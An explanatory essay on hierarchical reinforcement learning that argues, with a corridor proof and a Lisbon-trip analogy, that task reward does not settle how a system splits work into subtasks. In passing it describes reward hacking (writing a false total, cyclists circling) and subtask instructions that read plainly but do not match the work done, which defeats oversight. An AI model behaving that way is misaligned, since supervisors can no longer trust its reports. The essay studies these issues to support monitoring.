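# Why Reward Alone Does Not Determine How a Task Is Broken into Subtasks

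## Tasks, subtasks and what the reward measures

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller tasks, doing them in some order and combining the results. Some artificial intelligence systems follow a division that a programmer wrote. Others learn their own through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a system receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. The reward usually measures the finished task, and a task can often be divided in several ways that lead to equally good results. The system may therefore learn subtasks that a person would recognise, or ones that make no sense to anyone.

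Take the planning of a long weekend in Lisbon on a budget of 900 euros. One person organises the trip and two helpers do the legwork. The organiser could divide the work in several ways:

- By kind of booking. One helper finds flights, the other finds a hotel, and the organiser fits the sights around them.
- By day. One helper plans Friday and Saturday, including the flight out and the hotel, and the other plans Sunday and Monday, including the flight home.
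- By alphabet. One helper collects every offer from companies whose names begin with A to M, the other takes N to Z, and the organiser picks the best combination from the pile.
- By private code. The organiser writes "7, blue" on a card, and a helper of many years' standing knows that this means a hotel near the river.

With competent helpers, all four splits can produce the same flights, hotel and sights. Suppose somebody marks the organiser's work only by checking that the itinerary's dates fit and its total is under 900 euros. All four get the same mark, even though the split by kind of booking is the one most people would jot down, the alphabetical one is odd but possible to follow, and the code means nothing to an outsider. If the marker also deducted points for time spent, the marks might differ, but only because of speed, and the alphabetical split could well get the highest mark.

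Decompositions also differ in how small their subtasks are. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) follow a traveller's choices from whether to go at all, through flying or driving, down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone receiver. How small a step should be depends partly on who has to read it. *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field in the online magazine The Gradient, gives the example of a recipe, where "cut 4 carrots into slices" is enough for a human cook, who needs no advice on holding the knife.

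### States, actions, policy and return

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of time steps. At each step the system finds itself in a *state* (say, a flight in the basket and no hotel yet) and takes an *action* (it opens a page, or books a room). The environment then produces a reward and a new state. The system's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. Formally, a policy gives each available action a probability in each state. The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, with later reward possibly discounted:

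G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a booking system gets a reward of 1 when it produces a valid itinerary and 0 at every step before that. With γ = 1, its return is 1 however long it takes. With γ = 0.9 and the reward arriving on the tenth step, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so finishing in fewer steps gives a higher return.

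Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many attempts. A policy that achieves the highest possible expected return is *optimal*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, states that at least one optimal policy exists in the standard setting. There may be many such policies. The formula for expected return contains rewards and a discount factor, but no term for subtasks.

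### Systems with two levels

Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a level above the single action. The best-known way to do this is with the *option*, a reusable piece of behaviour. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three components: a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is an option for opening a door. It has a policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, may start only where there is a door, and stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option, waits until it stops, and then picks again.

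Any such arrangement also determines an ordinary policy over single actions, which Sutton and colleagues call the *flat* policy. The flat policy produces the same behaviour, though it may need some memory because the next action depends on which option is running. They define the value of the two-level policy as the value of its flat policy. The borders between options therefore do not affect the value unless they change the behaviour, and a proof that equivalent splits earn equal return starts from this fact.

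A second design has a *manager* and a *worker*. The manager sets *subgoals*, which are states or results for the worker to reach, and the worker chooses how to reach them. The idea goes back to feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1993. In that scheme, as The Gradient explains, the manager observes the world only coarsely and does not observe the worker's choices, and the worker is rewarded for reaching the subgoal.

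In a neural network, a subgoal is often just a list of numbers. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) describe a manager that sets goals and a worker that pursues them. They argue that if the two were trained together as a single network on the task reward, the manager's goals would lose their meaning and become "just internal latent variables of the model". They instead trained the manager to pick directions of change that tend to lead to high return, and gave the worker a bonus for moving in the chosen direction. The goals therefore had meaning because the designers had added something to the task reward. That meaning was limited, since each goal was a useful direction in a space that the network had itself learned, and a person might not be able to name it.

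In language model systems, an *orchestrator* is a model that hands out subtasks, and a *subagent* is the model instance that carries one out. The orchestrator tells the subagent what to do in a *subtask instruction*. According to *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator can typically delegate a subtask or finish, and in some systems it can also act in the environment itself. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* solves a task by delegating one subtask after another. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator either creates a subagent or submits the final answer in each round. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Two systems that return the same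 answer can differ in any of these decisions.

The orchestrator's subgoals are in words, so they look readable from the outset, unlike a manager's list of numbers. They still need careful reading, because familiar words can have an unfamiliar meaning.

### Outcome reward, process reward and the appeal of learned splits

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of the whole task, while a *process reward* depends on intermediate steps or subtasks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction for feedback on written reasoning in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They pointed out that it matters for comprehensibility, because people have to understand a task before they can demonstrate or select good steps. Checking the answer to a sum requires much less understanding.

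Many systems combine outcome and process rewards. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), for example, the orchestrator's reward combines task performance, cost, and whether its plans are well formed and executable. The last of these is a process reward, but it does not reward readability, because a plan written in private code can still be executable.

*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, describes two reasons to trust a system. Either it has done well on similar tasks, or each part of it does the right job and the parts fit together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly for the second reason, since nobody could rehearse the unfolding in space. Ought's cautionary example is MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the game. Because training tunes all the components together for reward and internal consistency, that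 component need not describe the game in a way a person could interpret.

A designer could write the subtasks down by hand, as some older frameworks required, but a fixed list fits only the situations its author foresaw. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors that meets a stuck door needing a push and a jiggle. They add that a badly matched hierarchy can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. The problem is worse for language models, because users may ask for nearly anything, and the right way to divide a legal search has little in common with the right way to divide a software repair. *AOrchestra* contrasts its orchestrator, which creates subagents on the spot and can improve its decomposition from experience, with systems that delegate to a fixed set of roles. Ought, which prefers process-based systems, also allows that the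 system itself may do the dividing, because it regards decomposition as one more subtask.

Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy of subtasks can take more data and computation than solving the task without one, so discovering one makes most sense when the system can reuse the subtasks or bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

### The strong form and the weak form

The claim that reward alone does not determine how a task is broken into subtasks has a strong and a weak form. In the *strong form*, nothing in training favours the subgoals that humans would choose. In the *weak form*, the task reward does not favour them, but something else in training may.

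Two terms help to distinguish the strong and weak forms of the claim. *Underdetermination* means that several decompositions earn exactly the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. A *tie-breaker* is anything other than the task reward that makes a system more likely to learn one of these decompositions than another. Tie-breakers could include the design of the network and whatever the system learned before reward training began. The strong form implies that no tie-breaker ever favors human subgoals, so one good counterexample would refute it. The weak form concerns only the reward function, and for a task in which the tie is exact, it can be settled without an experiment.

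Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, address a similar question about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. They observe that a reward for correct outputs puts no pressure on this reasoning except to help reach a correct answer, which is the weak form applied to reasoning. Yet they expect people to be able to understand the reasoning by default, because models first learn from enormous amounts of human text and carry over its habits. They also describe indirect pressures, such as training the final answer to score well with a scoring model, which can shape the reasoning too because largely the same network weights produce both. So for chains of thought they accept the weak form and reject the strong one, but they worry that much more outcome-based training could make the reasoning harder to understand.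 Their argument does not automatically apply to subtask instructions, because a subagent has to read and act on those.

Ought goes further than either form. It claims that if a system starts with a meaningful decomposition and is then tuned as a whole for a global score, its components will soon stop making sense in isolation. This could happen in two ways. If the meaningful decomposition and a scrambled one score alike, the system can drift from the first to the second, and the score won't correct it. If the scrambled one scores better, training actively favors it. Ought expects the second case because it thinks end-to-end training can almost always improve any single metric, but underdetermination by itself supports only the first.

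Sometimes the way a person would split a task is also the one that earns the most reward, perhaps because it wastes the fewest steps. In that case the split is rewarded for its efficiency, and a faster split that people couldn't read would earn even more.

### Two problems that look similar

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each decision contributed to a shared final result, which is hard in systems with many parts. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the final reward arrives only after several subagents have finished, often after dozens of steps each. Zhang argues informally that when many decisions share one final reward equally, the signal for any one of them becomes harder to tell from noise as the run gets longer. He also points out that a record of what happened after an orchestrator created a subagent does not show what would have happened without that subagent.

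Suppose we knew exactly what every helper on the Lisbon trip had contributed. Splitting the work by kind of booking and splitting it alphabetically would still both earn full reward. Measuring contributions better, or collecting more data from the untried branch, would resolve Zhang's difficulty but not the underdetermination. Conversely, even when a task has a single best decomposition, it can be very hard to find out which decisions mattered.

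*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the reward. If the marker checks only the figure in the box labelled "total", an organiser can write 899 there and book nothing, and the score will be wrong. In a case of underdetermination, the score is right and the trip takes place as planned. A marker who calls the hotel to confirm the booking prevents the hacking, but the score still doesn't depend on whether the organiser used plain words or "7, blue".

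The two problems can still interact. Cheating is easier to hide when nobody can understand the subtasks. A process reward added to favour readable subtasks also has flaws that a system can exploit. The system may learn to write instructions that satisfy the checker while it does the work as before.

### Why the wording of a subtask matters

If the itinerary for a weekend in Lisbon is good, how the organiser arrived at it may not matter. It matters more for systems whose results people cannot easily check, or whose mistakes have serious consequences, because people supervise those systems partly by reading what they set out to do. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way through a building. An observer learns very little from the forces at its joints, but can follow and correct a sequence of subtasks such as "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor". Korbak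 and colleagues want automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that developers can block or review the action.

Agent runs are producing more material to review. Zhang cites the Chinese company Moonshot's own figures for its Kimi models, which rose from up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps in one version to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in the next. Nobody will read every step of a run that long. The subtask instructions are much shorter, so they are a natural place for a supervisor to look.

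Reading subtask descriptions helps only if they are *readable* and *faithful*. A description is readable when a person who knows the task can tell from it what the subtask asks for and how that helps. It is faithful when it matches the work the system actually did under it. "Find a hotel near the river" is readable. It is faithful if the helper looks for hotels near the river, and unfaithful if the helper looks for flights because of a long habit shared with whoever gives it subtasks. The card with "7, blue" is unreadable to an outsider but may be entirely faithful, and a patient observer could work out the code by comparing cards with bookings.

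For a supervisor, the readable but unfaithful instruction is the worst of these, because someone who sees the code at least knows there is something left to understand. A reward computed from the finished itinerary is the same in every case. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a useful safety check even though it represents only part of the model's reasoning. The same seems true of subtask instructions, which can leave out a good deal and still be worth reading if what they state is true of the work.

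## Why the reward cannot tell equivalent decompositions apart

The four ways of splitting up the Lisbon trip earned the same mark because competent helpers would come back with the same bookings. For two-level systems in reinforcement learning, the same point has a short proof:

1. The flat policy of a two-level system gives each possible next action a probability, given the *history*, meaning everything that has happened so far.
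2. The probability of any particular course of events is a product of the flat policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The product has no term for the option that was running.
3. The return adds up rewards, and rewards depend only on states and actions. The expected return therefore depends on the two-level system only through its flat policy.
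4. Many two-level systems have the same flat policy, so they have exactly the same expected return.

In symbols, let H be a two-level system, τ a possible course of events and G(τ) its return. The expected return is

J(H) = Σ P(τ | flat(H)) · G(τ),

where the sum runs over every τ. If flat(H₁) = flat(H₂), then J(H₁) = J(H₂). Nothing in the proof requires the policy to be any good. Two clumsy systems with the same flat policy tie just as two optimal ones do, so the tie is there from the start of training to the end.

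The proof uses histories because the current state may not be enough to determine the next action. Sutton and colleagues give the example of one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down, which may call for different actions when the hand is in the same place. Averaging the options' action probabilities in each state, as if the manager drew a new option at every step, removes this dependence but generally changes the return, as Deng and Hanna (2026) point out in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*. They call the difference the *option commitment gap*. They also prove that a standard way of estimating a policy's value from old data, when applied to the averaged policy, converges to an answer that is wrong by exactly this gap, so more data cannot remove the error.

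Two decompositions with the same averaged action probabilities can perform very differently. Suppose someone stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit five steps away on each side, and tosses a coin to choose between left and right. If they stick with the result, they get out in 5 steps. If they toss again before every step, they need 25 steps on average. In both cases, averaging over the coin's two outcomes gives half left and half right at each spot. So two decompositions are guaranteed the same reward only if they lead to the same behaviour over whole histories.

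### A corridor of ten steps

The corridor now has positions 0 to 10, with the walker at 0 and a reward of 1 for arriving at 10. The best behaviour is ten moves to the right. In a two-level version, the manager names a position and the worker walks to it, repeating until the worker reaches 10. The manager can use or skip each of the nine interior positions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible splits. All of them produce the same ten moves, so they earn the same return.

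Suppose there is a doorway at position 4. Most people would split the walk there, going first to the doorway and then to the far end. This is one of 512 possible splits. Nine of them have a single subgoal, and in eight of those the subgoal is an ordinary patch of floor. The number of splits doubles with each step added to the corridor, so a 20-step walk has 524,288.

The Lisbon splits tie for a slightly different reason. A helper who works through companies alphabetically opens different web pages from one who looks only for flights, so the flat policies differ. The marks agree only because the marker sees just the finished itinerary. A penalty for each page opened would distinguish these splits, but no reward based on states and actions could distinguish the 512 splits of the corridor. Both kinds of tie occur together when a reward depends only on the result. For example, someone who has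 to walk four blocks east and four blocks north can take any of 70 shortest routes, and each route can be split in 128 ways.

### Renaming the messages

Suppose the task is split at position 5 and the manager has two messages, "middle" and "end", with their meanings swapped. The manager sends "end" first, and the worker, which has learned this code, walks to position 5. The manager then sends "middle", and the worker walks to position 10. The swap doesn't change the return, but anyone who reads the messages literally will think the worker went to the end first and then to the middle.

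This works for any set of messages. Let M(m | s) be the probability that the manager sends message m in state s, and W(a | s, m) the probability that the worker then takes action a. The probability of action a is

Σ M(m | s) · W(a | s, m),

summed over the messages. Pick any permutation σ of the messages, which is a way of swapping their names around. Have the manager send σ(m) wherever it used to send m, and have the worker treat σ(m) as it used to treat m. The sum has the same terms in a different order. If the manager's message stays in force for several steps, the result is the same, because both sides keep using the new name throughout.

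With k messages there are k! such codes, which is 6 for three messages and 3,628,800 for ten. There are more if the manager can choose its labels from a larger vocabulary. For example, labelling three messages with different letters of the alphabet allows 15,600 codes. In the corridor, a split into k stretches needs k messages, one per stretch. Adding up the codes for all 512 splits gives 8,877,691 two-level systems that all walk the same ten steps to the right.

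Some additions to the reward still do not distinguish equivalent decompositions. Klissarov and colleagues describe a method called *Diversity is All You Need*, which rewards skills that lead to recognisably different states. A second network predicts from the state s which skill z is running, and the reward for the skill is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q is the network's prediction and p is how often training picks that skill. If a designer renames the skills everywhere, including in the second network, every reward stays the same. The method encourages skills to differ, but chance determines which skill gets which label.

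### One option for the whole task, or one for each action

Two of the 512 splits hardly count as decompositions, yet both earn full return. One has no interior subgoals, so a single option covers the whole task. The other makes every position a subgoal, so the manager chooses each step.

Sutton and colleagues treat an ordinary action as an option that lasts one step, so a manager that picks single actions is already a policy over options. They note that adding longer options does not change the best achievable value, because single actions can ultimately do just as well. The standard formal model of a task is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every such process of the usual kind also has an optimal policy over single actions, so the task reward never requires a hierarchy. The Markov condition matters because a system that sees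 only part of the state may need some memory to do as well.

They also ran an experiment in which sensible subtasks were not enough. The agent moves through a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways, and a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They gave it eight options that a person would probably choose as subtasks, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two hallways.

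When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options found an optimal policy by the second round, whereas planning with single actions spread correct values by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not complete the task, because none of them stops there. An agent that had only those options learned quickly at first, but in the long run it did worse than agents that had single actions, with or without the options. The hallway options changed how fast the agent planned and learned, but they did not raise the best achievable return, and used alone they lowered it.

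When there is only one task, it is not always clear why a set of options should beat a single strong policy, as Young and Sutton (2023) concede in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*. Their answer concerns planning under uncertainty. In an unfamiliar grid where one unknown edge holds the prize, it makes sense to consider four plans, each of which heads steadily in one direction. A single policy that gives every direction a one-in-four chance at every step would very rarely walk straight to any edge. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), a hierarchical agent trained on the task reward alone did not outperform flat agents on tasks with difficult credit assignment. The agent that did best combined the hierarchy with separate rewards for its options.

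Two systems with equal return can still differ greatly in how easy they are to write down or learn. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) concerns reward machines, which are diagrams of states and transitions that specify which events a task rewards and in what order. Every hierarchy of these machines has an equivalent flat machine, but the size of the flat machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy. Learning the hierarchy can take a few seconds when learning the flat machine is often infeasible. This is a reason to use a hierarchy, but it doesn't depend on the reward, and it doesn't favor splitting the task at the doorway in particular.

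### Bonuses for reaching subgoals

If the task reward does not favour the doorway, a designer could add a bonus for reaching it, but careless bonuses have gone wrong before. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example in which a cyclist loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the cyclist then earns more by moving back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

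Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. The walker gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and gives the gain back when it returns. Over a whole attempt that starts in s₀, the bonuses add up to

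[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels against a negative term in the next bracket. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no choice of action can affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so the best policies remain the best. As Klassen notes, this identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies.

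In the corridor, with no discounting, a sensible designer might give potential 1 to positions 4 to 9 and 0 to the rest. The walker then gains a bonus of 1 on reaching the doorway and loses it on the last step. A designer could also choose arbitrary potentials, such as 5 at position 3, −2 at position 8 and 0 elsewhere. The walker then gains 5 on reaching position 3, loses 5 on leaving it, loses 2 on reaching position 8 and regains 2 on leaving it. In both cases the bonuses sum to zero and the total return is 1, so walking right is still the best thing to do. The proof holds for any potential, so it gives no reason to prefer potentials that correspond to human subgoals.

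Potentials do differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. Klassen points out that if the potential of each state equalled the best return achievable from it, the remaining learning problem would be easy. Ng and colleagues tried this idea on a grid where the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. They used the number of flags collected to estimate how much of the journey was left, so each flag raised the potential by the same amount. Collecting the flags is part of that task, so a potential built on them is a good estimate of progress, unlike one built on position 3 in the corridor.

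Optimal behaviour also does not determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) studies how to infer a reward from behaviour or other data, and extends the result of Ng and colleagues to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. An observer who sees only optimal walks along the corridor cannot tell whether the designer rewarded the doorway, position 3 or neither.

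The guarantee applies to a bonus given to the system as a whole. Many manager-worker designs, such as FeUdal Networks, instead reward the worker separately for following the manager, which can change what the system does.

### What training does when decompositions tie

Some learning methods keep a table of estimated returns for every state and action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a learner, when given potential-based shaping bonuses, makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without them whose initial estimates already include the potential. A subgoal bonus of this form therefore acts like a change to the initial estimates, which can matter a great deal when several solutions are equally good.

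Training does not compare the 512 splits and pick one. It makes many small changes to the system's parameters θ, usually in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, which is the *gradient* of J. Suppose there is a path of parameter settings θ(t) along which the return stays the same. Then

dJ/dt = ∇J · θ′(t) = 0,

so the gradient has no component along the path. On average, training pushes the system neither one way nor the other between tied solutions.

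The *option-critic*, a method for learning options directly from the task reward, shows what this looks like. As Klissarov and colleagues set it out, the method adjusts the probability that an option stops in a state according to

A(s′, o) = q(s′, o) − v(s′),

the value of carrying on with option o minus the value of letting the manager choose again. Once every option in the corridor walks right, either choice at position 3 leads to seven more moves right, so A is zero. It is also zero at the doorway. The exact gradient gives the system no reason to stop at one rather than the other. In practice agents of this kind often slide towards one of the two extremes, with options that last a single step or one option that does everything.

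Whether training can drift from one code to another depends on the task. Suppose there are two exits, each open half the time. Only the manager can see which one is open, and it has one message for each. Swapping the two messages by small steps means passing through a point where they no longer guide the worker, which then reaches the open exit only half the time. In such a task, training tends to end with whichever code it happened to move towards early on. In the corridor, the messages can be swapped gradually because both lead to the right. The worker can gradually start to walk all the way to position 10 when it receives "middle". "End" is then unused and can come to mean position 5, after which the manager can gradually switch to sending "end" first and "middle" second. The return stays the same throughout, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages this change. If the initial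 weights are random and no label has a special role in the network, each of the k! codes is equally likely by symmetry, so someone who reads "middle" and "end" into the messages has a one-in-two chance of having them the wrong way round. This argument does not apply to a language model that has read a great deal of English before reward training, because it does not start from a symmetric position.

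Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so the estimates are noisy. Suppose a manager has two messages, A and B, that the worker treats identically, and every attempt earns a return of 1. Let p be the probability of sending A. A basic policy-gradient method with learning rate 0.1 changes the log-odds of A by 0.1 × (1 − p) after sending A, and by −0.1 × p after sending B. At p = 0.5, each step is 0.05 up or down. The average step is zero, but every update still changes the log-odds, so the manager's preference wanders at random. The average step size shrinks near either extreme, so one run can spend a long time sending almost nothing but A, while another run of the same program may do the same with B. Many methods subtract the average return before each update to reduce noise. Here that would stop the wandering, because every attempt earns exactly the average,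 but some wandering would remain in a task with varying returns.

*Regularisers*, extra terms that designers add to training to keep it stable, also affect what the system learns. A common one, weight decay, penalises large weights. If the designer renames the messages by swapping the corresponding weights in the manager and the worker, the sum of the squared weights stays the same, so weight decay does not favour one code over another. It may favour some of the 512 splits, since a network might need larger weights to stop at some positions than at others, but I know of no reason why it would favour the splits a person would choose. Another regulariser rewards randomness in the choice of actions. Young and Sutton observe that there may be many optimal policies without it, and that with it the solution is unique. This determines the flat policy the system ends up with, but different hierarchies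 can still produce that policy. If the designer also rewarded randomness in the manager's messages, the manager with two synonyms would learn to use each half the time.

### The same problem elsewhere in machine learning

Ties of this kind are also known outside reinforcement learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing little more than the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The resulting models did equally well on test data from the same source but differed on harder tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. Test accuracy therefore did not determine which of these models the training would produce.

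The corridor walkers have the same flat policy, so they behave alike in all situations and no test of their behaviour can separate them. In practice, two trained systems may match only in the situations that came up in training. Suppose two workers both handle the last stretch well, one by walking right until it reaches the goal and the other by walking to position 10. If the goal moves to position 12, the first reaches it and the second stops short. The training reward never depended on this difference.

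In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a result closer to the renaming argument. They showed that, without assumptions about the model and the data, a network cannot learn from unlabelled images to represent each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or size, by its own number. This is because a representation that mixes the factors together can fit the images exactly as well. For example, if two factors are independent and both follow a standard bell curve, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers with the same distribution, each a blend of both factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. As with the manager's messages, a good fit does not show that the parts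 have the meanings a person wants them to have.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, found the problem in learning skills from recordings of behaviour. The usual method uses no reward and looks for skills that make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. One skill per recording achieves this perfectly, and so does one skill per time step, again the two extremes of the corridor. They saw such failures even on simple tasks. They added a penalty for the information needed to list the skills used in each recording, which is roughly the number of skills per recording multiplied by how unpredictable the choice of skill is. The penalty separates splits that the original objective leaves tied. Renaming the skills changes neither quantity, so splits that differ only in the names of their skills remain tied.

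The new objective alone was not quite enough to make training find the better solutions. Training still got stuck on skills that lasted a single time step, even though they scored poorly, so Jiang and colleagues had to force every skill to last at least three steps while the model was learning.

### What the argument assumes

It is a theorem that systems with the same flat policy earn the same expected reward if the reward depends only on that policy. In practice, training may not be able to produce all of these systems, and the reward may depend on something else about them. Three assumptions matter most.

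**The worker can adapt freely.** In the corridor I let the worker walk to any position the manager named and learn any code the manager used. A worker that could walk only three steps before getting lost would rule out many of the splits, and one that understood only plain English would rule out nearly all of the codes. Training the worker on its own local reward can matter too. Options can match the best flat policy, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that a manager and worker trained this way may fall short of it, because each level learns for local goals and not for one global objective.

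The return in the corridor does not include a penalty for the manager's messages. With a penalty of 0.01 per message, the split with no interior subgoals would have the highest return.

**There is only one task.** If the corridor never changes, a single option that walks its whole length is as good as any other decomposition. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) argues that when there are more tasks than options, a system cannot keep one option per task, so options work better as parts shared by several solutions. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) judges options by how quickly they let a system reach high return on new tasks, but notes that researchers don't agree on what makes an option good. If other walks in the same building also passed through the doorway at position 4, a skill that ended there would be useful in all of them, while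 one that ended at position 3 would not have that advantage.

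## What can break the tie, and whether it favours human subgoals

The 512 ways of splitting the corridor tied because the worker could walk any distance, messages carried no penalty and the walk never changed. Few real systems meet all three conditions. Limiting how far the worker can walk, penalising messages or adding a second task can make some splits better than others, but the best splits may not be the ones a person would pick.

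### Limits and costs in the corridor

Suppose the worker gets lost after 4 steps, so no stretch between subgoals can be longer. This rules out 111 of the 512 splits, and the remaining 401 still tie. One of them stops at positions 1, 2, 6 and 9, with no apparent reason for those positions.

Now suppose each call to the worker reduces the reward by 0.01. Ten steps, taken at most four at a time, need at least three calls, and there are six ways to split them into three. The first two calls can end at positions 4 and 8, 4 and 7, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 3 and 6, or 2 and 6. All six splits give a reward of 0.97, and every other split gives less.

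Three of the six stop at the doorway at position 4, but only by luck. If the doorway were at position 5, none of them would stop there. The five steps on each side would need two calls each, which makes four in all, so a split at the doorway would earn 0.96 at best. The best splits also change with the distance the worker can walk:

| Longest walk per call | Fewest calls | Splits with that many calls | Of these, stop at 4 | Of these, stop at 5 |
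|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 steps | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 steps | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a worker can walk at most five steps, position 5 is the only best subgoal, whether or not there is a door there. This limit would be a good reason to choose the doorway only if the doorway caused it, for example if the worker always got lost on entering a new room.

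If every message costs the same, limits and costs do not affect codes. Each of the six best splits still has 3! = 6 ways to match three messages to three stretches, so 36 systems tie for first place.

### Many journeys through one doorway

A penalty per call favours a few long subtasks, while reuse favours shorter ones. Suppose there are 10 starting points in one room and 10 destinations in the next, with a single doorway between them. A system that learns each journey whole needs 10 × 10 = 100 routes, while one that splits journeys at the doorway needs 10 routes to it and 10 from it, or 20 in total.

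Stopping saves 80 routes but adds a call to every journey. If each journey happens once, that is 100 extra calls, so stopping is worthwhile when learning a route takes more effort than 1.25 calls. If each journey happens a thousand times, the threshold rises to 1,250 calls. So a system that learns routes with little effort and then runs for years may do better with the hundred whole routes. With two starting points and two destinations, stopping saves no routes, because both systems need four.

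The doorway is special here because all the routes pass through it, which is also why people notice it. But if it were a passage three cells long, stopping at any of those cells would give the same saving.

*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* turns this idea into an objective for a set of tasks:

J = Σ (return on task n) − c · Σ (number of options considered on task n).

Each time the agent makes a choice, the second sum grows by the number of available options, and c sets the penalty per option. The penalty is there because a planner has to work out where every available option leads, so making fewer choices, with fewer options at each, takes less computation.

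In a worked example, the agent starts in the left of two rooms, has four possible goals in the right one, and can learn one option. The best place for the option to stop is the cell just past the doorway. If it stopped in the doorway, the agent would have to make an unnecessary decision to step right, whatever the goal. Beyond the next cell, the best direction depends on the goal, so a longer option would be wrong for some goals. A person would probably describe both versions as "go into the next room", so the objective favours a readable subtask here, though it doesn't end quite where people would mark it on a map.

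The experiment used a grid of four rooms, with 20 goals for training and 16 others for testing. The agent had four single actions and could learn two options. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and each decision a penalty of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The learned options went round the rooms in opposite directions and stopped at the entrances, much like two hand-designed options. In the best runs, planning for the test goals took no more computation with the learned options than with the hand-designed ones.

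The learned options even scored slightly higher. On entering a room, they sometimes followed its edges and corners because most of the training goals were there. A person would be unlikely to choose this as a subtask, but it was useful for reaching those goals. The choice of training tasks therefore matters a great deal, and in this work a person chose both the tasks and the number of options.

### The shortest description

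Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, started from a different aim. They wanted the set of subtasks that makes it easiest for an agent to discover the best behaviour on a whole collection of tasks. Imagine an agent that fills in its choices at random. If it has k alternatives at some point, it picks the right one with probability 1/k, and the probability of getting everything right is the product of these fractions. The best hierarchy makes that product as large as possible. Taking logarithms, this is the same as minimising

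L = log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + …,

which is the number of bits needed to write down all the solutions.

A subtask saves bits because its steps need writing down only once. It also adds bits, because it is one more option to choose from wherever it is available. At a place with four neighbours, a choice takes 2 bits, but if two subtasks are also available, a choice among the six options takes 2.58 bits.

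The hundred journeys give a simplified example of the saving. Suppose each takes ten steps, with four possible directions at each step, and the doorway is halfway. Writing out every journey in full takes 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 bits. Writing out the 20 half-routes takes 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 bits. Specifying the two half-routes in each journey, at log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits each, adds 864 bits and brings the total to 1,064.

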